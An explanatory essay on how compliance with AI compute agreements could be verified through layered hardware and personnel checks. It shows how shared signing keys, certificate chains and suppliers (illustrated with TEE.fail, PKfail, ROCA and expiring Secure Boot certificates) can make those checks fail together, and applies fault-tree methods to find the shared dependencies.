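# Common-mode failure in layered verification of AI hardware

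## How AI hardware is verified, and how separate checks can fail together

AI verification means checking whether a government or company that runs large numbers of AI chips follows rules it has accepted. Such a rule might cap the computing power that goes into one model, or require safety tests before wide release. The party that runs the chips and says it complies is called the prover, and the party that checks is called the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) took both terms from computer security and applied them mainly to agreements between states. In such agreements, the prover may be a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier may be a rival government or an international body. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects as a third party, while the United States and the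 Soviet Union checked each other directly.

Verification matters because a state may refuse to hold back its own AI work if it cannot tell whether its rivals are doing the same. Chips are a practical thing to check because building the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips working for months, and chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats hardware checks as one of three components an agreement needs, along with the rules themselves and an institution to enforce them.

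### Whether any agreement requires it yet

As of early December 2026, none of the AI understandings announced by the United States and China requires either country to verify anything about its hardware. At their Washington summit in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and benefits and a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how that would work in practice, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump also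 promised "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The closest thing to a legal requirement is the Chip Security Act, a US export measure. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has yet to pass. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that lets officials check whether someone has diverted them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, interprets the text as letting the Commerce Department choose from about four kinds of mechanism, including location checks and periodic audits, any one of which would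 be enough. The US government would be policing only its own exports, possibly with a single check.

Layered verification is therefore mostly theoretical. Baker and colleagues describe a partial exception, a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used security features of existing hardware to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

### What the verifier has to establish

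In the scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, the prover begins by declaring which large clusters of AI chips it owns and what it has run on them, including the models, data and code. It makes these declarations through technology that keeps the contents secret from the verifier. The verifier then has four things to establish:

- **1A:** the declared computing happened as the prover described it, so that a given model really came from the stated code and data;
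- **1B:** that computing, taken as accurately described, obeys the rules;
- **2A:** the declared clusters did no large amount of undeclared work;
- **2B:** the prover has no large undeclared clusters.

If all four subgoals hold, no large violation is possible. A prover who wants to cheat needs to get past only one of them and will choose the one where detection is least likely, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest subgoal. This is approximate because a cheater could also spread small violations over several subgoals.

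Few devices cover even one subgoal on their own. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) models a verifier who reads a trusted power meter while the prover controls the workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states. The analysis has to assume that the declared computation ran, because a power meter cannot confirm this. The meter therefore helps with 2A only after another measure has established 1A, and if that measure is wrong, the meter reading also loses much of its value.

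### Six layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They define a layer as a set of similar measures that covers all four subgoals and so could verify compliance on its own.

The on-chip layer uses security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and an approved operating system. That software can use a private key inside the chip to sign a report of what the chip is and what software it is running, a process called attestation. Confidential Computing runs an agreed program on data that neither side can see or alter. Together, these features could let the chip certify which code and data produced a model. To deal with hidden clusters, the layer would need chips that block forbidden work.

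Having AI chips report on their own computation gives a more direct view of it than any other layer, but no layer has worse security problems, because the prover owns the chips. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and for the hardware root of trust, the component that all later checks assume is trustworthy. Hardware flaws are also hard to fix after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rates workload attestation on AI chips as needing research and development before governments could rely on it.

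Two further layers use separate devices. Network taps copy a sample of the data that chips or servers exchange, and the verifier looks for discrepancies with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a variant that taps the link between the data centre and the outside world. The verifier records a short digital fingerprint and a time for all traffic crossing the link, and the prover must later show, on request, that its declared workloads match. Analog sensors measure power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, from which the verifier estimates how much computing took place and whether the declared work accounts for it. Alongside the sensors, trusted chips would re-run random segments of the declared work to check whether the results are about the same.

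Operators could fit these devices to existing chips, and the verifier could choose suppliers it trusts. But their measurements would be less precise because everything has to be inferred from outside the chip, so a modest amount of undeclared computing could go undetected within the margin of error.

The remaining layers depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each can provide evidence on every subgoal, and none requires new technology. They work because large AI projects have involved many people (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini). But a state could confine a violation to a small, closely watched group, and Baker and colleagues expect the automation of AI work to leave fewer potential witnesses.

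They call the whole stack "six largely independent verification approaches with substantial redundancy". They also warn that the on-chip and off-chip layers "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" on many research and infrastructure problems. This warning is about how strong each layer is, and more research on each layer would not necessarily make the layers independent.

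By their own account, some of the layers are not fully independent. They concede that chips that refuse forbidden work are only partly redundant with other ways of finding hidden clusters, because someone must first locate the chip factories and perhaps the older machines, probably by non-technical means. Their off-chip list has only one measure for subgoal 1B, tests on separate trusted chips, so the tap layer and the sensor layer would both depend on it. They also note in an appendix that many technical measures face the same security problems, which may allow "shared solutions". These would save a great deal of work, but they would also make several measures depend on the same component.

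### Common-mode failure

Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because reactors have backup pumps and valves that sometimes fail along with the equipment they back up. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, keeps a database of such events. In the 2007 edition of the NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System*, an event belongs there if it meets four criteria:

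1. Two or more components fail, become degraded, or have a defect that would make them fail when called on.
2. This happens within a period short enough to put the success of the safety task in doubt.
3. The failures come from a single shared cause and coupling mechanism.
4. The failures lie within the boundary that analysts have set for the component.

In verification, the components are the verification measures, and their task is to detect a violation. The relevant period may be as long as a forbidden training run, which can last months. The fourth criterion can decide the result. For example, an analyst who treats a network tap as only the box on the cable, leaving out its clock, its firmware and the machines that analyse its recordings, will not notice if the power meters use the same clock.

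The NRC separates the third criterion into two parts, the cause and the coupling factor. In its example, two pressure-relief valves failed to open because someone had set their opening pressure too high. The human error is the cause. The coupling factor is whatever exposed both valves to that error, such as a common procedure or maintenance crew. In another case, a small difference was enough to break the coupling. Air had collected in a pipe that supplied three pumps. The two pumps that drew from the top of the pipe lost suction, but the third drew from the side and was unaffected.

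Defending only against the root causes of failure leaves the coupling between components in place. The NRC notes that such defences make each component more reliable but do not necessarily reduce the fraction of failures that components share. Similarly, better protection for an AI chip's signing key improves every measure that uses the key, but those measures still depend on the same key.

The chance that two verification measures both fail is the chance that the first fails multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives the right answer only if the failures are independent. Otherwise the true figure is often higher, but some links between layers help. For example, staff who might report tampering with a chip make the on-chip layer less likely to fail.

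The NRC prefers the term "common-cause failure" because the older term, "common-mode failure", describes the symptom (several components failing) more than the cause. The NRC's definition is also narrower. When one component simply needs another, as a pump needs electricity, NRC analysts include that dependency explicitly in their model of the plant and don't count it as a common-cause failure. A verifier judging a proposed system will seldom have such a complete model. It is therefore safer in verification to use "common-mode failure" in the wider sense of several measures failing together because of a shared element, such as a key, a supplier, a piece of software or a limit on what the measures can observe.

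### Accident and deliberate exploitation

The NRC sorts causes into seven categories: design and manufacture, staff error, external environment, processes inside the component, the state of another component, unknown, and other. Leaving out sabotage is reasonable for a database of equipment failures at power plants, but it limits how much a verifier can borrow from it. The recorded failure rates come from accidents, whereas a cheating prover deliberately looks for an element that the checks share, and owns the building where they take place.

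A cheater can also control the timing by arranging the failure before beginning the violation, whereas an accidental failure does harm only if it overlaps with a moment when the measure is needed. The cheater also has a strong reason to keep the measures looking as if they work. A stopped pump will usually set off an alarm, but a subverted measure may go on reporting that nothing is wrong. The result is a joint miss, a violation that two or more measures all fail to report.

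The personnel layers offer some protection against an attack on the technical ones, because deliberate tampering needs people, who may reveal it. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that a change to an existing chip design would by default be known to many people in the company and would need several layers of approval. A shared element probably weakens that protection too, since defeating two measures through one part should take fewer accomplices than defeating them one at a time.

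### Two checks and one key

Suppose a verifier wants to confirm that a chip is still in its declared data centre and still doing its declared work. Servers at known locations send the chip a signal and time its reply, which gives its rough position. The chip also sends regular attestation reports on its work. It signs both the replies and the reports, and the verifier sees that they agree and counts them as two pieces of evidence.

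If a chip's location and work reports are signed with the same private key, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, warns in the *Summary* of its verification research that current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake a chip's location. The attacker could also use the key to sign false work reports. Timing still limits how far away the replying device can be, but it cannot show that the device is the declared chip. Both checks can therefore pass while the declared chip is in another location, doing different work from what was reported.

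A visiting inspector can count the chips in the racks without relying on the key. But if the inspector identifies each chip by having it sign a message, that identification depends on the same key as the other two checks, and the visit can independently confirm only that hardware is present.

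## List what each measure depends on

Two checks can look independent when both rely on the same signing key, so judging a layered system starts with listing what each measure depends on. The verifier can make most of this list from design documents, before anyone installs a device and without estimating how likely any part is to fail.

A measure turns a physical fact, such as a chip drawing current or a rack standing in a certain room, into a verdict. Most measures do so in six steps: a sensor detects the fact, a device processes the reading, a key signs the result, a link carries it to the verifier, software or a person analyses it, and someone reports a pass or a fail. For each step, the verifier lists the keys, suppliers, software, clock, power supply, network link and people that the step depends on, along with the boundary of what it can observe. Many of these entries will be "none",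 which is better than a blank because a blank could also mean that nobody checked.

### An invented installation

The following installation is invented. A prover has declared one cluster of AI chips in one building, and the verifier applies five measures to it:

- **Chip attestation:** the chips send signed reports of what software they are running.
- **Location check:** servers at known places, called landmarks, time each chip's signed replies.
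- **Network taps:** devices on the cables between the cluster and the outside world record a fingerprint of all the traffic.
- **Power metering:** probes on the chips' supply cables record how much current the chips draw.
- **Inspections with seals:** inspectors count the chips by eye and check that the numbered seals on the racks are the ones they left last time.

The verifier accepts the signatures on the attestation reports and location replies because the chip vendor uses its signing key to certify each chip. The taps and power meters send their data out through one gateway, a computer at the edge of the site. The inspectors take their notes home on paper.

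Power metering is a good measure to trace first because it looks simple. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. Software compared each five-second window with earlier reference recordings of permitted work and raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked different. With complete reference recordings, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The table below applies this method to the invented installation and adds the signing and transmission steps that a real deployment would need.

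| Step | What happens | What the step relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A probe picks up the current in the supply cable | Probe maker; the staff who fitted it; whoever keeps the prover's hands off it |
| Processing | A digitiser turns the signal into numbers | Digitiser maker; its firmware, clock and power supply |
| Signature | The meter signs the recording | The meter's key |
| Transmission | The data gateway forwards the recording | Gateway hardware and software; the site's outside line |
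| Analysis | Software compares the recording with the reference | Analysis code; the reference recording; the alarm threshold |
| Report | An analyst decides whether an alarm needs investigating | The analyst; the written procedure |

The measure depends on a reference that the verifier has to record on the operator's chips while they run what the operator says is permitted work. This dependency is easy to miss because Kimpson assumes that the verifier owns the probe and that the operator cannot touch it. Kimpson tested several flawed references. When the reference covered only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, an obvious failure. The reference has two parts, one for fitting the model of permitted work and one for setting the alarm threshold. When only the threshold part included idle time, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm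 on permitted work. A reference that the operator deliberately corrupted could cause a failure that is just as hard to notice.

Attestation has more dependencies, and many of them belong to the vendor. NVIDIA's *Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, a checklist for people who run attested systems, covers the service that checks the reports, the reference values for approved software and firmware, the certificates, and the revocation data, which identifies withdrawn keys. If any of these is missing or out of date, attestation should fail visibly. A wrong entry worries me more unless someone other than the vendor can check it, because a reference value that approves bad firmware would produce an ordinary pass.

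Baker and colleagues note that the hardware vendor normally decides which software a chip may start, although it may be possible to transfer that authority to the verifier. The cryptographic method also needs an entry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that this method is built into the chip's hardware, so replacing an obsolete method means replacing the chip.

The location check reuses part of this path. In the version that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, the chip signs its reply with a unique private key. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), such a check only requires a device to reliably attest to its own identity, so location and attestation share the identity key by design. Nvidia is developing a version that times replies to servers it runs, according to *Near-Term Verification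 Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). In that version, the vendor would appear twice in the list, at the signature step and at the sensor step.

The recorded positions of the landmarks must also be correct. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports that one of the 169 probes that answered replied faster than was physically possible from its registered location. Comparison with the other 168 exposed the error. A verifier with three or four landmarks would have far fewer to compare against.

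*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* already provides part of the list for the taps. Its diagrams mark which components each side relies on, and its text gives the main assumption, that someone physically monitors the building to ensure all traffic crosses the device. The path also continues beyond the device, to the prover's store of original data and to a separate facility that re-runs sampled work. The design leaves this re-running to other proposals, including one in which the prover does it under chip attestation.

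### The dependency table

Once all five paths are written out, the verifier can tabulate which elements each measure depends on. The table below includes only the shared elements and one representative private element for each measure.

| Element | Attestation | Location check | Network taps | Power metering | Inspections | Measures affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor key | ● | ● | | | | 2 |
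| Data gateway | | | ● | ● | | 2 |
| Outside line | ● | ● | ● | ● | | 4 |
| Declared site | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 5 |
| List of approved software | ● | | | | | 1 |
| Landmark servers | | ● | | | | 1 |
| Tap devices | | | ● | | | 1 |
| Reference recording | | | | ● | | 1 |
| Inspectors and seals | | | | | ● | 1 |

All five measures cover only the declared site, so they can all work perfectly and still miss forbidden work that the prover does in a building it never declared.

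Cutting the outside line stops four measures at once, while the chips can go on computing. The verifier will notice that the data has stopped, whereas it gets no such warning when a key or gateway is subverted. An outage cannot hide a violation for long if the rules treat missing data as a failed check, but if they excuse outages, the line belongs with the other dangerous elements.

### From the table to a fault tree

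A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below, joined by gates. An event above an OR gate happens if any of its causes happens, and an event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. Here the top event is that all five measures miss a violation. Below it is an AND gate with one branch per measure, and each branch is an OR gate over the elements in that measure's column. The attestation branch is "vendor key or list of approved software or declared site". It leaves out the outside line on the assumption that silence counts as a failed check.

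To find the minimal cut sets by hand, pick one cause from each branch, write down the combination, and repeat until no combinations remain. Then strike out every combination that contains a smaller one. The invented installation has 162 combinations, which reduce to five minimal cut sets:

1. the declared site;
2. the vendor key, the data gateway, and the inspectors and seals;
3. the vendor key, the tap devices, the reference recording, and the inspectors and seals;
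4. the data gateway, the list of approved software, the landmark servers, and the inspectors and seals;
5. all five private elements.

If the measures shared no dependencies, only the last of these sets would exist, and a cheating prover would have to defeat five separate things. Because they do share some, defeating one is enough if the prover can hide a second building, and defeating three is enough if it cannot. The sets don't include the probability of any of these failures, which is much harder to estimate.

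Each kind of violation needs its own tree. Suppose that the prover secretly trains a model on declared chips in the declared building. The location check passes because the chips are where they should be, and counting chips and reading seals doesn't show what software is running. That leaves three of the five measures, namely attestation, power metering and the taps, and taps on the outside cables would catch the training only when its results left the building. Compromising two elements, the data gateway and either the vendor key or the list of approved software, is now enough to defeat all three.

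### Bills of materials

The table lists only what each measure depends on directly. A tap device is itself a computer with an operating system, software libraries, a network card and a clock. A bill of materials is a supplier's list of what is inside a product. For software, it should give each package, its version, its supplier and the other packages it depends on. For hardware, it should give the boards, chips and other parts, and who made each one. If the verifier has bills of materials for the tap and the power meter, it can search for names that appear in both. It may find, for example, that the two devices use the same encryption library to sign their data.

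Such a list is more useful when it is detailed and names parts consistently. If one supplier lists a network card as a single part and another lists the chips on its card, a search will not find a chip that both cards share. A bill of materials also describes only the product as delivered, so it will usually omit later dependencies, including the keys, the power supply and the people who install the product.

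### Comparing suppliers' lists without revealing them

Suppliers may refuse to show these lists to a customer, let alone to a competitor. Cloud computing ran into this problem years ago. Some companies rent servers from both Amazon and Microsoft so that one can cover for the other. But a storm in Dublin once took out a power source and its backup generator, and both providers' clouds in the region were down for many hours. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*, proposed that an auditor look for such shared dependencies before anything fails. Zhai (2015), in *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds*, gives the details.

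Software on each machine records the routes that network traffic takes, the hardware components and their model numbers, and the programs and the packages they use. The auditor builds a fault tree from these records and searches it for minimal cut sets, which Zhai calls minimal risk groups. An exact search becomes impractical as the tree grows, so the prototype can instead simulate many random component failures and note which combinations bring the system down. On a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices, a million random trials found 92% of the minimal cut sets in 90 minutes, while the exact search took 1,046 minutes.

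The case studies suggest that people are poor at spotting overlaps unaided. Using the network layout of a real data centre, Zhai counted 190 ways to choose two racks that would back each other up. Only 27 had no unexpected shared elements, so an operator choosing at random would have had a 14% chance of picking one of those pairs. In a small test cloud, the management software put both copies of a storage service on the same physical server.

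When suppliers will not disclose their lists, the comparison runs on encrypted ones:

1. The suppliers agree on a standard name for each component.
2. Each supplier encrypts every name on its own list, shuffles the list and passes it to the next supplier.
3. That supplier encrypts and shuffles it again, and so on until every supplier has encrypted every list.
4. The encryption gives the same result whatever the order of the keys, so a component that appears on two lists ends up as the same string in both. The suppliers count the matches without learning which components match.

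The output is the Jaccard similarity, the number of components common to all the lists divided by the number of distinct components across all the lists. Zhai compared four database programs in pairs and got figures from 0.14 (MongoDB and CouchDB) to 0.51 (Riak and MongoDB). The method is fast enough for long lists, taking each supplier about 200 seconds when three suppliers had 100,000 components each.

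The similarity figure is a problem for AI verification because it gives every component the same weight. Two lists of 1,000 components that share only one have a similarity of about 0.0005, which looks like near-perfect independence even if the shared component is the signing key. Zhai's naming scheme also treats two versions of a library as different components, although the same flaw may affect both.

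The method also assumes that suppliers list their components honestly. Zhai acknowledges that a supplier could omit components to look more independent, and suggests two remedies. One is trusted hardware that attests that each supplier is following the protocol, but this would add another root of trust that might be shared. The other is for suppliers to sign and keep the data they used so that an authority can audit it later. That seems a better fit for a verifier, provided that the agreement gives someone the right to inspect the data.

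### How aircraft makers look for common causes

Aircraft makers have the same problem with backup instruments and controls. Their standard guideline for safety assessments, ARP4761 from the engineering standards body SAE International, includes a common cause analysis in three parts. Jama Software's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* summarises the parts as they stand in the revised edition. Zonal safety analysis examines each compartment of the aircraft for hazards to the equipment located together there. Particular risk analysis examines outside hazards, such as fire or lightning, that could reach backups in several compartments. Common mode analysis examines whether the backups share a weakness through their design, manufacture, maintenance or software.

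*On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014) explains that inspecting compartments is useful even when engineers have diagrams of every system, because analyses based on schematics don't sufficiently cover how the hardware is physically installed, especially where space is tight. The invented installation's dependency table has the same limitation because it comes from design documents. A walk through the building might reveal that the gateway, the tap devices and the digitisers all sit in one locked room, and that the prover holds the key. That room and the circuit that powers it would then each need a row in the table.

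The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, gives examples of common causes that a verifier could use as a checklist. They include the loss of a power supply, a failed sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements, installation or maintenance. For complex systems that need redundancy, the guidance says a fault tree may be necessary to determine "whether redundancy actually exists". The verifier should also write down who controls each item on the checklist.

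### How lists go wrong

Secrecy leaves gaps in the list that the verifier cannot fill, since a chip vendor may not disclose its firmware or its own suppliers, and a prover may keep the layout of its building secret. The cautious response is to write "unknown" and treat two unknown entries as a shared dependency until someone shows otherwise. Zhai's tool simplifies fault trees in a similarly cautious way, by ignoring backups deep inside the system, which can overstate the risk of failure but never understate it.

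Stopping too early is harder to notice, because the list looks complete. In the invented installation, the reference recording for the power meters has a single mark in the table. But someone has to confirm what the chips were running while the verifier recorded it, and attestation is the obvious way to do that. The facility that re-runs work for the taps may use attestation as well. If both do, the taps and the power meters also depend on the vendor key, and a compromised key can defeat four measures. The gateway then drops out of the cut set of the key, the gateway, and the inspectors and seals. For secret training on declared chips, compromising the key alone is then enough.

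Tracing a measure's dependencies can reasonably stop at an element that the verifier controls or can examine directly, or at one that the agreement explicitly requires both sides to trust. A vendor's certification does not qualify, because it depends on the vendor's keys, staff and suppliers.

The tools don't collect information about people and procedures, so these get left off the list. Zhai's records cover networks, hardware and software, and have no field for the contractor who fitted both the taps and the power probes, or for the written procedure the contractor followed. The prover's staff may escort every inspector and also restart the gateway when it crashes. On the verifier's side, one analyst may read all the alarms. Replacing that analyst with several AI models may help less than it seems to. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that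 nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes.

Even a good list goes out of date. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) argues that audits before deployment, including Zhai's, cannot detect problems that later network and software updates introduce, and proposes a fresh check at each important change. For the invented installation, that means repeating the exercise whenever the vendor issues new firmware, the prover replaces the gateway or a different contractor takes over maintenance. Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini (2024) describe a way to build common mode analysis into software that generates fault trees from a model of the system, which would make the exercise easier to repeat. Paper reviews will still miss some dependencies, which will show up only in a drill, when the verifier deliberately disables one element and a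 measure that should not depend on it stops working.

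## Check the keys and certificate chains

A certificate names its issuer, so a shared key is one of the easier dependencies to find from documents. In the hypothetical installation, the vendor key supports both chip attestation and the location check. Tracing one report through the whole verification process shows where these and other measures share dependencies.

### How a verifier checks a chip's report

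A device signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. The issuer of that statement has a certificate too, and so on, forming a chain up to a root certificate that the verifier accepts without further proof.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the checks that the company's software makes on a report from a GPU, the most common kind of AI chip. They amount to five steps:

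1. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip must include it in the report. This stops a prover from handing in an old report again. A location check needs the same protection.
2. The verifier checks the chip's signature. As Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain, the chip's identity rests on a key that NVIDIA fuses into it. Attestation meets the location check here, and it also meets the inspection if inspectors identify chips by having them sign a message.
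3. The verifier follows the device's certificates up to NVIDIA's root and confirms that none has expired. All NVIDIA chips meet at this root, including those in any separate facility that re-runs the prover's work.
4. The verifier compares the report's measurements, which are short fingerprints of the firmware and settings in use, with reference values that NVIDIA publishes in two signed files. One file covers the driver, the software through which a computer controls the GPU. The other covers the firmware that the GPU loads when it starts. A power meter's reference recording depends on these files if attestation is the evidence of what the chips were running during the recording.
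5. The verifier asks an online service whether the issuer has withdrawn any certificate. It does this for three chains, one for the report and one for each reference file. Every measure that accepts signatures from these chains depends on the answer.

NVIDIA certifies the chip, defines which software counts as correct, and decides when a certificate stops being valid. Splitting these steps among several computers does not add an independent check.

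Some results are neither a pass nor a failure. If an issuer puts a certificate on hold, which suspends it without permanently cancelling it, NVIDIA's software attaches a warning to the report. The verifier should decide beforehand whether to treat a chip with that warning as verified, so that the decision isn't left to whoever is on duty.

Using a second company's service may also add less than it appears to. Intel's service checks a server's main processor (CPU) and its GPUs together, and Intel (2026) describes its own service and NVIDIA's as two independent verifiers. But Intel checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, so neither company would catch the other's mistakes. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error and no result for either chip. Intel can also check the GPU's report with software it runs itself, without relying on NVIDIA's verdict,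 but that software still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA.

### TEE.fail: one source of trust under two schemes

A GPU cannot protect a workload without help from the CPU. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing requires a CPU that can isolate a virtual machine (a software-defined computer running inside a real one) from the server's operator. Intel CPUs do this with TDX, and AMD CPUs with SEV. Intel also has an older scheme, SGX, which protects a smaller piece of software called an enclave. A protected area of either kind is called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

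In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that SGX and TDX attestation both depend on one Intel-signed component. They obtained its key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false reports for either scheme, so a verifier who asked for both an SGX and a TDX report would not have had two independent pieces of evidence.

The researchers also defeated the GPU check, without needing a GPU's key. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and the applications they tested accepted it. The work then ran on unprotected GPUs while the checks passed.

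According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU driver inside the protected virtual machine sets up an encrypted session with the firmware on the GPU. A remote verifier does not see that session. It infers from the CPU's report that the virtual machine is running sound software and that this software has checked its own GPU. If the CPU's report is false, the verifier has no basis for that inference.

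Secret, a blockchain network that uses SGX to keep its contracts confidential, depends on a different shared key. All the machines that validate its transactions hold the same master key. Chuang and colleagues recovered it through one machine, without using the attestation key, and that exposed the whole network's confidential data. A set of network taps that all store the same secret would have this weakness even if every tap's attestation were sound.

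Choosing a different CPU supplier would not reliably have avoided the problem, because the researchers also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, the newest they tested. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for a similar setup, and a state with a large AI programme could afford either.

### Why "out of scope" matters here

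The CPU makers did not dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's GPUs should resist "basic physical attacks" but not "sophisticated" ones. But only the CPU protects data in the server's main memory, so NVIDIA's broader promise cannot hold there if the CPU maker excludes the attack.

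The exclusion is reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard the building. In verification, the prover owns the building and is the party under suspicion, so the excluded attacker matters most. A verifier can use these features only if physical controls outside the chip, such as seals, cameras or resident inspectors, keep the prover from working on the hardware unobserved. The dependency table should then list those controls for every measure that relies on the chip's signature.

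Chuang and colleagues recommend restricting where protected machines are located. Users can check that the hardware is in a trustworthy cloud facility or, more strictly, accept only particular CPUs that they know are in secure places. The researchers expect the weakness to last because Intel told them that an update cannot fix the memory protection in existing CPUs.

For AI verification, the first remedy can become circular. The verifier might trust attestation because a location check places the chips in a secure building, but accept the replies in that location check because attestation identifies the chips. Neither result then supports the other. The stricter remedy avoids this circularity if inspectors record the CPUs in person and control access to them afterwards.

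### Shared keys and shared key generators

In PKfail, which the security firm Binarly disclosed in July 2024, many products contained the same platform key. The holder of a PC or server's platform key can change the list of software signers that Secure Boot accepts. American Megatrends, a firmware supplier, had created this key for testing and labelled it as untrustworthy, but device makers shipped it in hundreds of models under brands including Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. The private half of the key leaked, which made Secure Boot ineffective on all of those models at once. A verifier comparing only brand names would have counted several suppliers and missed the shared key.

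The ROCA flaw, which a team led from Masaryk University published in 2017, is harder to spot because the affected devices all had different keys. A library from the chip maker Infineon generated keys that were much weaker than their length suggested. These keys were in laptop security chips, smart cards and about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, whose certificates Estonia suspended in November 2017.

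A list of keys and issuers would catch PKfail but miss ROCA, so the verifier also needs to record where each key was generated and with what software and hardware. If the tap supplier and the power-meter supplier both bought the same security chip, their keys may differ but share the same weakness. Flaws in other shared firmware cause similar problems.

### Failures with no attacker

Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates show how a date alone can affect many machines. Every Windows device since the introduction of Secure Boot has carried the same set of Microsoft certificates, according to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*. The set dates from 2011, and three of its certificates expired in 2026:

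- On June 24, the certificate that authorises changes to the machine's lists of allowed and revoked software.
- On June 27, the certificate for start-up software from other companies, which many Linux machines depend on.
- On October 19, the certificate that signs the program that starts Windows.

Microsoft had replacement certificates from 2023 and began distributing them through Windows Update in January 2026. It expected most machines to update automatically, according to *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), which covers desktops as well as server versions of Windows from 2012 to 2025. Before the first deadline, Notebookcheck explained that a machine that missed the update would still start normally but could no longer receive new entries for its lists of allowed and revoked software.

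After the first certificate expired, machines that had missed the update kept working but could no longer learn that a signer had become untrustworthy. In the invented installation, the tap devices, the data gateway and the computer that analyses power recordings might share this problem even if they came from three suppliers. A verifier should ask for evidence that each machine received the new certificates, because a machine can operate normally without them.

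GPU attestation also depends on certificates that can expire. Intel's sample report covers two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs whose device certificates last until 9999. For both chips, the certificate for the firmware reference file expires on October 17, 2027, and the one for the driver reference file expires on December 8, 2027. Unless NVIDIA renews the files, a verifier that rejects expired certificates would fail to attest every chip with those versions on the same day. NVIDIA's version 2 rules count a reference file's signature as valid only if its certificate chain passes verification, which includes checking the expiry date.

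A repair can also make genuine chips fail attestation. NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels on some chips from its Hopper generation, the one before Blackwell, so that customers can keep using the chips. The repair changes the measurements in the attestation report, and older drivers do not recognise the new values. NVIDIA describes the resulting failures as harmless, recommends a newer driver, and tells customers to refer to its advisory when explaining the failures to their security teams.

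That explanation is enough for a company checking its own machines, but it's weak coming from a prover whose chips have just failed attestation. The verifier would want the vendor's repair record for each chip's serial number and a fresh report under the newer driver. Otherwise, the prover could blame a harmful fault on a known harmless one.

### Location checks and the on-chip key

A location check combines a timing measurement with a signature from the chip. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most about 100 kilometres between the verifier and the responder. The signature proves which device answered. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100 chips.

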